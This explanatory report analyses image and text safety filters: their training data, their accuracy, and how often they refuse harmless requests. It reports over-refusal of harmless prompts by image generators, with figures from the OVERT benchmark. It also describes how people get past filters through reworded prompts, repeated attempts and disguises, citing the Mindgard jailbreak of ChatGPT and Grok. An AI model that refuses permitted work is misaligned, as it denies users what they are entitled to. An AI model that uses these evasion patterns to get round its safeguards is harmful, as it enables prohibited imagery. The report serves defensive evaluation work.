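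This rule reduces the number of violating pictures labeled safe, but by less than it appears to, because some violations are effectively checked by only one classifier. If two classifiers each missed 30 percent of violations independently, only 9 percent would get past both. For violent pictures without nudity, which only Q16 effectively checks, the miss rate would stay near 30 percent. False alarms also add up, so if each classifier wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless pictures, together they would mislabel up to 20 percent.

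*ShieldCLIP* also chose its image generator according to the caption, using FLUX for captions that implied nudity and SDXL for the rest. A model trained on these images might therefore learn to treat FLUX's style as a sign of nudity.

The accuracy of automatic labels depends heavily on the labeller. A training set labelled by Stable Diffusion's filter would have had about four wrong labels in ten, judging by the labels two people gave pictures for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. Unclear pictures can't explain most of the disagreement between the filter and these two people, because the two agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.786).

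*No Safe Dose* ran its four automatic judges over 1.5 million web photographs, and all four called 93.9 percent of them safe. The judges agreed much more closely here than on generated pictures, which suggests that real photographs are easier to judge, but most of that agreement concerns obviously harmless photographs. Individually, the judges flagged 0.94, 1.07, 1.18 and 3.38 percent, which adds up to 6.57 percent, and at least one judge flagged 6.1 percent. Because the two totals are so close, at least nine in ten of the flagged photographs must have been flagged by only one judge. The judges' different policies explain some of this, but a developer would still get a very different set of violating examples depending on which judge they used.

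### ShieldGemma 2 and planned variety

Google built variety into its training images from the start. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image checker of the same name, which Google made by fine-tuning its small vision-language model, Gemma 3. Given a written policy and an image, the checker estimates the probability that the image violates the policy. Google trained it on three policies, covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore.

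Google starts with a definition of the policy and its exceptions. A model then lists topics and sub-topics, contexts, regions, groups of people and visual styles such as pixel art. Each prompt combines one entry from each list, and Google's image generator, Imagen, turns it into a picture. A total of 70 entries, for example 30 sub-topics, 10 contexts, 10 regions and 20 styles, gives 60,000 different prompts. Google generated about 10,000 pictures per policy in various shapes and resolutions, and revised the lists after looking at the results.

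Combining the lists this way should weaken the link between a harm and its usual style. An ordinary collection might show wounds mostly in photographs, whereas this process also includes prompts for wounds in pixel art. But the pictures won't cover any harm or style missing from the lists.

Google also used 120,000 real pictures, several times the number it generated from the lists. They came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. Google ran a text classifier on the captions of a random sample, kept the pictures whose captions the classifier rated more than 10 percent likely to break a policy, and drew the 120,000 at random from those. The low threshold let in many uncertain cases, but a violating picture with a harmless caption would still rarely be selected. The text classifier's blind spots therefore also affect which pictures the image checker is trained on.

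To get borderline images, Google looked for image prompts on which its earlier text classifier, ShieldGemma 1, disagreed with a much larger Gemini model, then generated images from those prompts. Unlike active learning, this method can find a classifier's confident mistakes, as long as the larger model is right.

Another Gemini model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training pictures. It received the policy and a few worked examples, and it broke each decision into smaller steps. This saved much human labelling and makes it quick to add a new policy, but any consistent error by Gemini becomes part of the training data. ShieldGemma 2 learned to answer yes or no for every example, and to add a short reason for half of them.

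### Did the variety help?

The table compares ShieldGemma 2 with the original Gemma 3, GPT-4o mini and LLaVAGuard, all given Google's policies. The first three rows use Google's own test pictures, about 500 per policy. The remaining rows use 603 pictures from UnsafeBench that Google relabelled to fit its policies.

| Test | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | LLaVAGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
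| Google's set, sexual, F1 | 0.886 | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Google's set, dangerous, F1 | 0.937 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| Google's set, violence, F1 | 0.850 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.570 |
| UnsafeBench, sexual, F1 | 0.642 | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.421 |
| UnsafeBench, dangerous, false positive rate | 11.3% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 31.4% |
| UnsafeBench, violence, false positive rate | 4.1% | 42.7% | 37.5% | 59.9% |

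Google's own test favours ShieldGemma 2 because the test pictures came from the same kind of process as the model's generated training pictures. GPT-4o mini and LLaVAGuard caught every violent picture in that test but scored poorly on F1 because they also flagged many harmless ones. The published precision implies that GPT-4o mini flagged about 70 percent of the harmless pictures in the violence set. Google also chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3 but used yes-or-no answers from GPT-4o mini and LLaVAGuard. This probably made little difference, since ShieldGemma 2 lost less than a point of F1 when it also gave yes-or-no answers.

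The results for sexual content on UnsafeBench are more informative. ShieldGemma 2's F1 was 24 points lower on UnsafeBench than on Google's set, but the original Gemma 3, which was trained on neither, fell by 32 points. UnsafeBench's pictures were evidently harder to classify or included fewer violations, and that alone could explain ShieldGemma 2's drop. Its lead over Gemma 3 grew from 6 points to 14. This is good evidence that the training carried over to another team's pictures, although half of UnsafeBench comes from the web, as did most of ShieldGemma 2's training pictures.

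Relabelling left too few violations in the other two categories for a useful F1 score. On dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 100 percent and the two general models had 80 percent, but very few pictures could account for the difference. The dangerous-content pictures were originally labelled as self-harm, which is only part of what Google's policy on dangerous content covers.

When Google retrained the checker without the borderline pictures, F1 fell by 2.4 points for dangerous content and 2.7 for violence, and didn't change for sexual content. Most of the benefit of including the pictures was fewer false alarms. In the violence test, the published rates correspond to about 45 false alarms without them and 35 with them, and the version trained with them also caught one more violation. Google didn't run the same comparison for the varied lists of topics and styles, or for the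 web pictures. The full checker clearly improved on Gemma 3, but it's unknown how much of that improvement came from the planned variety.

ShieldGemma 2 did less well in other teams' tests. *SingGuard* (2026) compares checkers on six sets of pictures using the original labels. ShieldGemma 2 had an average F1 of 0.708 and LLaVAGuard 0.781, which reverses the order in Google's tests. On UnsafeBench as a whole, they scored 0.532 and 0.578. ShieldGemma 2 was trained for only three policies, so it was bound to do poorly on some of UnsafeBench's 11 categories. But it also scored lower than LLaVAGuard on pornography (0.727 against 0.873) and violence (0.739 against 0.991), which its training did cover. Differences in how the datasets define a violation could explain this. Google warns in the *ShieldGemma model card* that the checker is highly sensitive to the wording of the policy it is given, and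 that its training and test data may not represent real use.

Google has not replaced the checker, and Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists no later version. Other teams have built several newer checkers, including SingGuard, which also adapts to a written policy. In SingGuard's tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which does well on text, had an F1 of 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and 0.19 on pictures of violence. The SingGuard team concluded that a checker needs to be trained on a balanced set of images, and that examples combining text and images aren't enough.

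### When developers can't make or share the pictures

Developers can't freely use any of these methods for child sexual abuse material. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, so they can't generate examples, collect them from the web or share them for labelling.

Some developers train classifiers on proxies, such as an estimate of a person's age, instead of real material. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, classifiers trained on real material can detect a broader range of indicators, and the two approaches miss different things. A safety engineer choosing a tool usually can't find out which approach the vendor used.

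In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, for a new classifier of this kind. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any classifier in this field. ROOST makes free safety software and added the classifier to one of its tools, so it has an interest in the launch.

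The data came through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. This avoids the problems of proxies but limits the training data to what investigators have already found and what outside organisations can provide, so OpenAI can't correct a gap by generating 10,000 more pictures, as Google could.

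The classifier has to handle both photographs and generated images, and it gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). ROOST notes that the card gives separate results for the two kinds of image. This matters because a single average could hide worse performance on generated images, as it would have for several checkers in UnsafeBench.

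The most serious limitation described in the card is uneven recall. The main signal detected about 61.3 percent of the violating images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other reported racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set resembles real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The cause isn't known, but possible explanations include too few examples in the training data, differences in image quality, and differences in how people assigned the tags. The classifier was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

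Precision on a test set can also differ greatly from precision on real traffic, mainly because violations are much rarer in real traffic. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate has 99 percent precision if half the test images are violations. If one image in 10,000 is a violation, the same classifier's precision is about 1 percent, and reviewers would have to look at more than a hundred flagged images for each real case.

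Independent tests would help show whether other classifiers have the same gaps, but legal limits on the data make them difficult. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers built on other collections, such as the United Kingdom's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently, but no other developer has published the figures needed to compare them. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started a research project on the accuracy of these tools.

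## What does broader training cost in wrongly refused requests?

Harmful examples from new settings teach a filter to associate more words and styles with violations, and many of those also occur in harmless requests. Suppose a training set has 40 prompts that mention surgery, 4 of them harmful. To catch more gore, the developer adds 200 harmful prompts that mention surgery. Now 204 of the 240 surgery prompts, or 85 percent, are harmful, and a filter that relies on the word will probably refuse a nursing tutor who asks for a picture of surgery for a lecture.

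The remedy is to add harmless surgery prompts too. With 200 of them, the harmful share falls to 46 percent, and the word "surgery" becomes a weak predictor of harm. The classifier can then reduce its loss only by learning another difference between the two groups, such as whether the prompt dwells on the injury. This works best when the harmless examples match the harmful ones in wording, style and setting, as in the paired pictures OpenAI composed for DALL·E 3's image checker.

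The same problem arises with images. If a developer tries to fix a checker's misses on artistic images by adding only violating paintings to its training data, the checker may learn to associate paintings in general with violations.

### What a 1 percent error rate means

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

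Perfect recall would hardly help, since the filter would still produce 9,990 wrong flags for every 1,000 correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. If violations were as common as in Markov and colleagues' random sample of text traffic (3.4 percent), 77 percent of the original filter's flags would be correct.

OpenAI reported 4 billion images a week. If each came from a separate harmless request, a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly block 40 million requests a week. But one request can produce several images, and the real false positive rate may be much lower. At 0.05 percent, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's later text filter flagged, 2 million requests a week would be wrongly blocked.

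### How often do image generators refuse harmless prompts?

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a large test of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, in image generators. The test contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones. Its nine categories are individual privacy, public information about organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence.

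Most of the harmless prompts began as questions in WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot prompts that includes harmless questions likely to trigger refusals. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn these questions into image descriptions and write variations on them. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions rarely triggered refusals, Gemini generated new prompts from instructions and examples. It then removed prompts it classified as harmful. The researchers checked 100 prompts per category, and people agreed with at least 92 percent of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category.

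The last step was to remove prompts that were too obviously safe. The researchers gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times. For five of the categories, they kept prompts it refused at least once, but for illegal activities they kept only those it refused all eight times.

Gemini made the harmful set by changing a sample of the harmless prompts just enough to make them harmful. For example, it turned a bloody dagger in a production of *Macbeth* into part of a real crime scene. The set doesn't include adversarial prompts.

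Cheng and colleagues tested five systems released in 2023 and 2024, using up to 200 prompts per category from each set. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or the picture was harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
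| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The first column doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are refused, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to be refused. Some refusals may also have been correct, since a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture that an image checker should block. Three vision-language models judged the pictures that the systems did produce from harmless prompts and, by majority vote, rated 5 to 11 percent of them harmful, depending on the system.

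Across systems and subjects, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. They call this a fundamental trade-off, which seems too strong. Some of the correlation comes from differences in how much the systems filter. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had only an image checker that looks mainly for sexual content, so it refused almost nothing, harmful or harmless. Among the systems with more filtering, DALL·E 3's developer interface refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro.

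Cheng and colleagues attribute that result to DALL·E 3's text filter, which uses a language model. FLUX1.1 Pro relied on checking the finished picture. It refused 97 percent of harmful prompts about violence, but also 86.5 percent of the harmless ones. It refused only 10 percent of harmful prompts about individual privacy, where a picture often looks innocent without its prompt.

On prompts about illegal activities, two systems did worse than random refusal would have, because they refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 and 58.4 percent. Cheng and colleagues suspect critical flaws in how these systems decide what to refuse. Their prompt selection may partly explain the result, because they required Chameleon to have refused each harmless prompt in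 this category eight times out of eight but didn't require this for the harmful versions.

Whether a refusal is wrong also depends on the company's policy. *OVERT* treats requests for images of crimes in a video game as harmless, but a company with many young users might forbid them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT applied stricter rules than the developer interface because it serves a broader public, so some of its refusals may have been deliberate. The test compares finished systems, so it can't show how much of the over-refusal came from broader training data.

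### Does rewriting the prompt help?

Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts to make refusals less likely. The rewrites either added a reassuring context, such as an educational purpose, or replaced sensitive words with neutral ones. People then judged whether each new prompt kept the original meaning. The table gives refusal rates before and after rewriting.

| Category | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
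|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Refusals fell in every case, but many users would have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for. ChatGPT accepted 26 percent of the harmless prompts about illegal activities before rewriting and 97 percent afterwards. Only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, so between 41 and 44 percent were both accepted and faithful. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the drop in refusals. For sexual content on FLUX1.1 Pro, the share that was both accepted and faithful could even have fallen, from 38 percent to as little as 24 percent.

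The researchers rewrote only harmless prompts. A reassuring context might also help harmful requests get through, so a company would need to test the rewriting on both kinds of prompt.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A company can reduce wrongful refusals by raising the filter's threshold, but the filter will then miss more violations. Better training data can make harmful requests score higher relative to harmless ones. The table continues the example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, again with invented rates.

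| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 |
| Original, lower threshold | 98% | 3% | 980 | 29,970 |
| Retrained, set for higher recall | 98% | 1% | 980 | 9,990 |
| Retrained, set for fewer refusals | 95% | 0.4% | 950 | 3,996 |

Lowering the original filter's threshold catches 30 more harmful requests but refuses 19,980 more harmless ones, or 666 for each additional harmful request caught. The retrained filter can catch the same 30 without refusing any more harmless requests, or it can catch the same share of harmful requests as before and refuse 60 percent fewer harmless ones. Someone still has to set its threshold, which determines how much of the improvement goes to catching harmful requests and how much to reducing wrong refusals.

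That decision depends on how bad each error is. If missing a harmful request is w times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and p is the chance that a particular request is harmful, refusing is the better choice when:

p × w > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + w)

If w is 9, the company should refuse requests with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If w is 99, the threshold drops to 1 percent. A company would presumably choose a much higher w for child abuse than for a copyrighted cartoon character, and so set a lower threshold for child abuse. The formula requires an accurate p, but many safety classifiers produce poorly calibrated scores.

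Adding another check can have much the same effect as lowering a threshold. OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator on thousands of conversations from outside testers, with and without ChatGPT's own refusals. With only the checks on prompts and pictures, the system produced prohibited output 4.5 percent of the time and wrongly refused 5.9 percent of the time. Including ChatGPT's refusals reduced prohibited output to 2.9 percent but raised wrong refusals to 14.4 percent. The testers were trying to get around the safeguards, so the rates on everyday requests were probably much lower.

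A classifier can wrongly flag fewer requests without missing more harmful images. In OpenAI's experiments for DALL·E 3, the false positive rate more than halved at nearly the same recall. More recently, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48 percent fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. Since correct flags would stay about level, wrong flags would have to fall by at least 48 percent. Raising the old tool's threshold would normally have lost some of the abusive images too. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of better data from other changes to the classifier.

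A company can also change its policy, which changes what counts as an error. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI relaxed its strict restrictions on GPT-4o's image generator and let public figures opt out of being depicted instead of blocking all depictions of them. Some training examples labelled as violations then show requests that are now permitted. Unless the company relabels them, the filter will keep enforcing the old rule.

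### Who bears the errors?

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. If the rate is 3 percent for a fifth of harmless requests and 0.5 percent for the rest, the average is 1 percent, but that fifth accounts for 60 percent of the wrongful refusals. People whose ordinary work resembles prohibited content are likely to be the most affected.

Requests for medical pictures are easy to refuse wrongly because the pictures can contain nudity, wounds or both. OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 broke its policy by producing, for example, nudity in a medical context, and it used such cases to improve the system. A checker trained to treat these cases as violations also needs examples of permitted anatomical drawings, or it may refuse those too. *OVERT* has no separate results for medicine, but its harmless prompts about sexual content include sex education.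 Imagen 3 refused 68 percent of the harmless sexual-content prompts, and DALL·E 3 refused about a third.

Artists have a similar problem with life drawing and stage violence. For history and news, a picture's purpose may not be visible in it. A battlefield with casualties could illustrate a school lesson, accompany a news report or be meant to shock, and a checker that receives only the image has to treat all three alike. A checker that also receives the prompt is less likely to wrongly refuse the request for a First World War field hospital, although a user can misstate the purpose.

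Pictures of women are at risk of being wrongly blocked even when the request has nothing to do with sex or violence. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its generators' training data, it removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. According to the DALL·E 3 card, possible reasons are that public image collections contain more sexualised pictures of women and that the filter learned biases of its own. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) already had a section on fixing the bias that data filters introduce.

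For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters that removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation. This enlarged the training set and reduced the generator's bias against producing pictures of women. These filters didn't refuse users' requests, but a classifier trained on similar data could also learn to associate women with sexual content and block a picture of a woman in swimwear more readily than one of a man.

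The generator can also cause wrong refusals. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts. If a checker blocks such a picture, the user gets a refusal for something the generator added. OpenAI's method of redrawing flagged pictures avoids some of these refusals. The launch version of DALL·E 3 produced suggestive or borderline pictures for 0.7 percent of a set of prompts chosen to provoke them.

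Developers can correct uneven errors only if they measure them. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that researchers have documented demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years, and that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. Their main example, the uneven recall of OpenAI's child-safety classifier, concerns missed violations. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5 don't give even an overall rate of wrongful refusals. Both report how often adversarial prompts lead to prohibited pictures, but a system that refused every request would score perfectly on that measure.

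## Can broader training keep up with people who choose their prompts?

A filter's average miss rate measures how often it misses the harmful prompts people usually send. But someone who wants a prohibited picture can keep using whichever kind of prompt the filter misses most often. Broader training can greatly reduce the average miss rate while barely changing the rate for that kind of prompt, as in this invented example.

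| Kind of harmful prompt | Share of harmful traffic | Missed before broadening | Missed after broadening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Uncommon | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| Rare | 1% | 60% | 55% |
| All harmful prompts | 100% | 4.25% | 2.65% |

The average weights each miss rate by its share of the traffic, so before broadening it is 0.95 × 3 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 60 = 4.25 percent. Broadening removes more than a third of the misses. But a person who sends only rare prompts still gets past the classifier 55 percent of the time, down from 60, and needs an average of 1.8 attempts to succeed instead of 1.7.

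Users can also change their prompts in response to the filter. If they learn that rare prompts get through more often, and those prompts grow to 10 percent of harmful traffic while familiar ones shrink to 86 percent, the retrained filter misses 7.4 percent of harmful traffic overall, a higher share than the old filter missed on the old traffic.

Real filters can have equally uneven results. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to protect chatbots. In March 2026, the filter's F1 score was between 77 and 94 out of 100 on six public safety tests, but only 22 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a subject it had not been trained to block.

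### Repeated attempts

Suppose a well-defended system lets 1.09 percent of adversarial attempts through. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0109)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 10 percent for 10 attempts, 42 percent for 50 and 89 percent for 200. Halving the success rate per attempt lowers the chance for 50 attempts to 24 percent, but making 100 attempts raises it back to 42 percent.

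Real attempts aren't independent. A prompt filter usually gives the same text the same score, so 50 copies of a blocked prompt may all fail. If a prompt gets past the filter, the generator draws a different picture each time, which the image checker may misjudge. People also learn from refusals, so their later attempts are more likely to work.

The number of people who succeed also depends on how skill is distributed among them. Suppose 95 percent of the people trying have a 0.2 percent chance per attempt and the other 5 percent have an 18 percent chance. The average is still 1.09 percent, but after 50 attempts only about 14 percent of people have succeeded, including nearly all the skilled ones. If everyone had the average chance, about 42 percent would have.

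A filter that judges each request separately treats the fiftieth attempt like the first. Suspending accounts limits how many attempts a person gets. If the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, its owner has about a 5 percent chance of success instead of 42 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Someone who can easily open ten accounts gets the 50 attempts back, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

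Suspension also makes false alarms more harmful. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a customer who makes 500 harmless requests would get about five wrongful flags. A rule that only counted flags would eventually close the accounts of the heaviest legitimate users, so the company would have to consider how often the flags occur and how serious they are.

### When a patch leaves variants open

In June 2026, the British security firm Mindgard told the BBC that an innocuous-looking request had led ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI said it had added safeguards, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). But Mindgard said small variations still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

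The two companies' statements are compatible. A patch that stopped 90 percent of variants would still leave a tester who tried 20 with an 88 percent chance of finding one that worked, if the variants were independent. Neither news report gives a success rate before or after the change, so we know the gap didn't close completely but not how much it narrowed. The checks on the finished picture failed, and the prompt filter had little to detect if the request really looked innocuous.

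Success can also vary between testers. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the same request also worked on the chatbot Grok when Mindgard tried it, but that Grok repeatedly refused it when Axios did. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. A developer who tries a reported prompt a few times and sees only refusals could therefore be wrong to conclude that the system is safe.

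### Harms that nobody defined

More training data can't teach a classifier to block something that is labeled acceptable. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes a test in which the *Guardian* asked chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab but refused to remove a dress. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, then removed it after the testers reworded the request.

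ChatGPT wrote that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. It also wrote that exposing the hair of someone who wears a headscarf can violate her privacy or religious practice. Chatbots' explanations of their own safeguards aren't reliable, but the results fit a policy focused mainly on nudity.

Gemini first refused, citing a rule against altering real people without their permission, so the rule seems to have existed but failed to block the reworded prompt. ChatGPT and Grok, by contrast, apparently had no rule that covered the hijab.

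Suppose a company trains an image checker on 1,000 edits that remove a dress, labelled forbidden, and 1,000 that remove a hijab, labelled allowed. A checker that learns these labels perfectly will allow every edit that removes a hijab. Another 10,000 examples labelled the same way would only reinforce this, and the company's tests would show no errors because they use the same labels.

Someone has to write the missing rule, and it may not be simple. A woman who edits her own portrait is in a different position from a stranger who edits it to humiliate her. The *Guardian* ran its test after a French member of parliament shared a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The software used to alter it is unknown. An edited picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, so a rule based on consent needs information that more pictures can't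 supply.

Rules also tend to follow public complaints. In January 2026, after widespread criticism of sexualised images of real people, X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok's account on the site from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A restriction on exposed skin doesn't cover edits involving a hijab.

Harm may occur even when nobody is looking for a weak point. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter from a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reports a test of 25 paid image and headshot services. When the researcher uploaded photographs of women in hijabs, 22 of the services replaced the hijab with generated hair. The other three gave inconsistent results and sometimes kept a distorted hijab. This looks more like a fault in the generators than in their filters, but an image checker with a suitable rule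 could have caught it by comparing the upload with the result.

### What have theorists proved about filters?

Two theoretical papers prove that filtering has limits no amount of training data can remove. Both concern language models and rely on strong assumptions.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters that judge what a text means instead of looking for fixed patterns. They show that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that this result assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

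Their other theorem does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its output in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know which disguises the user can undo. If the filter must therefore treat a disguised output like the original, it has to permit everything or forbid everything.

That assumption is hard for an image generator to meet, because the generator would have to follow the user's instructions exactly. The picture's purpose also matters, because someone who posts a violent image to shock people needs them to recognise the violence, and an image checker can then in principle recognise it too.

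In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals in use. They also assume that certain cryptographic puzzles can't be solved quickly, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved.

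These proofs use specially constructed models, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived. Related theorems cover much slower filters but assume that the model cooperates with the malicious user. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as DALL·E 3's system did, but assumes that a hidden watermark can survive any edit the filter is allowed to make.

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model it guards. Some image companies already use reasoning models as monitors, and these may need as much computation as the generator. Ball and colleagues respond that such a powerful filter raises the question of how to make it safe.

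They also prove that a filter on finished outputs can fail even if it computes for longer than the model. This applies where harm is hard to judge from the output, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Gore is much easier to recognise than the danger of a technical diagram, which depends on the diagram's accuracy, so the result is probably less of a problem for many image checkers than for text checkers.

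These theorems rule out certain guarantees, but they don't give a miss rate for any actual filter. Ball and colleagues prove only that some models have no adequate prompt filter. Even a model that nobody can guard completely could have a filter that stops most of the harmful prompts it receives.

### Does an incomplete defence help?

Glukhov and colleagues say developers can still reduce the risks, and recommend treating filtering as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Computer security often relies on defences that a determined attacker can eventually defeat, because making attacks slower or riskier discourages some people and gives defenders time to notice the rest.

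In the invented example, suppose the company collects enough rare prompts to reduce the miss rate on them from 55 to 5 percent. A person who previously needed 1.8 attempts on average would need 20. If the company also closes accounts after five blocked attempts, the chance of success with one account falls from 98 to 23 percent, assuming independent attempts. Reducing the miss rate on familiar prompts from 2 to 1 percent would not slow this person down, although it would stop more of the harmful traffic.

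Avoiding a filter can make a prompt less effective. In a test of a text defence, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found that prompts reworded to avoid one of the defence's checks succeeded 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for the originals. The rewording may have weakened whatever had made the prompts work. However, it targeted only one check, and someone who adapted to the whole system might do better.

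Making a working prompt harder to find deters fewer people if only one of them has to search for it. Once somebody publishes the prompt, others can copy it, and it keeps working until the company closes the gap. How long that takes depends on how quickly the company finds the prompt and whether retraining on it also stops the variants.

### How well does quick retraining generalise?

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could retrain a prompt filter using just one successful example of each of six known ways around chatbot safeguards. A language model wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts for each method, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and harmless prompts.

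The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attempts of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants kept out of training. Averaged over both groups, the success rate was 1.3 percent after training on the generated prompts and 12 percent after training on repeated copies of the originals. Refusals of harmless prompts rose very little, but Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because the training included harmless prompts from the same collection as the test.

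Automatically written text patterns, a more sophisticated kind of blocklist, also worked well on attempts of the same kind but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained filter did. The retrained filter evidently learned something broader than the wording of its examples. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when people study the new filter and respond to it.

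Ming and colleagues provide evidence from a system in use. Starting in April 2026, Sangfor retrained its filter after finding threats in customers' traffic. Language models wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples for each new threat, and the system kept at least the most useful half, including every example the current filter got wrong. The table gives the F1 scores for six threats in the order Sangfor added them. Three are disguises that put known harms into new forms, and the other three are subjects that the filter's training had not covered.

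| Threat | Original filter | After training on earlier threats only | After training on this threat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disguise A | 72.7 | – | 96.7 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Disguise B | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Disguise C | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised the filter's score on a new threat by 3 to 11 points, and training on the new threat itself then added another 11 to 74. Disguise C is the most informative case because the filter still scored only 68.7 on it after five rounds of retraining. Broader training does help against new threats, but on this evidence most of the gain comes only after someone has found the threat and supplied examples.

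In the fifth round, an extra training stage meant to correct the filter improved its scores on all five threats in the training data but lowered its score on disguise C, which it hadn't yet seen, from 73.2 to 68.7. This is a single case, but it is a reason to test each update on threats absent from its training data.

Retraining generalised much better to other versions of the same disguise. Ming and colleagues built three extra test sets from published methods that the training pipeline had not used. When Sangfor trained the filter on the corresponding disguise, its scores on these sets rose from 75 to 94, 89 to 98 and 77 to 92.

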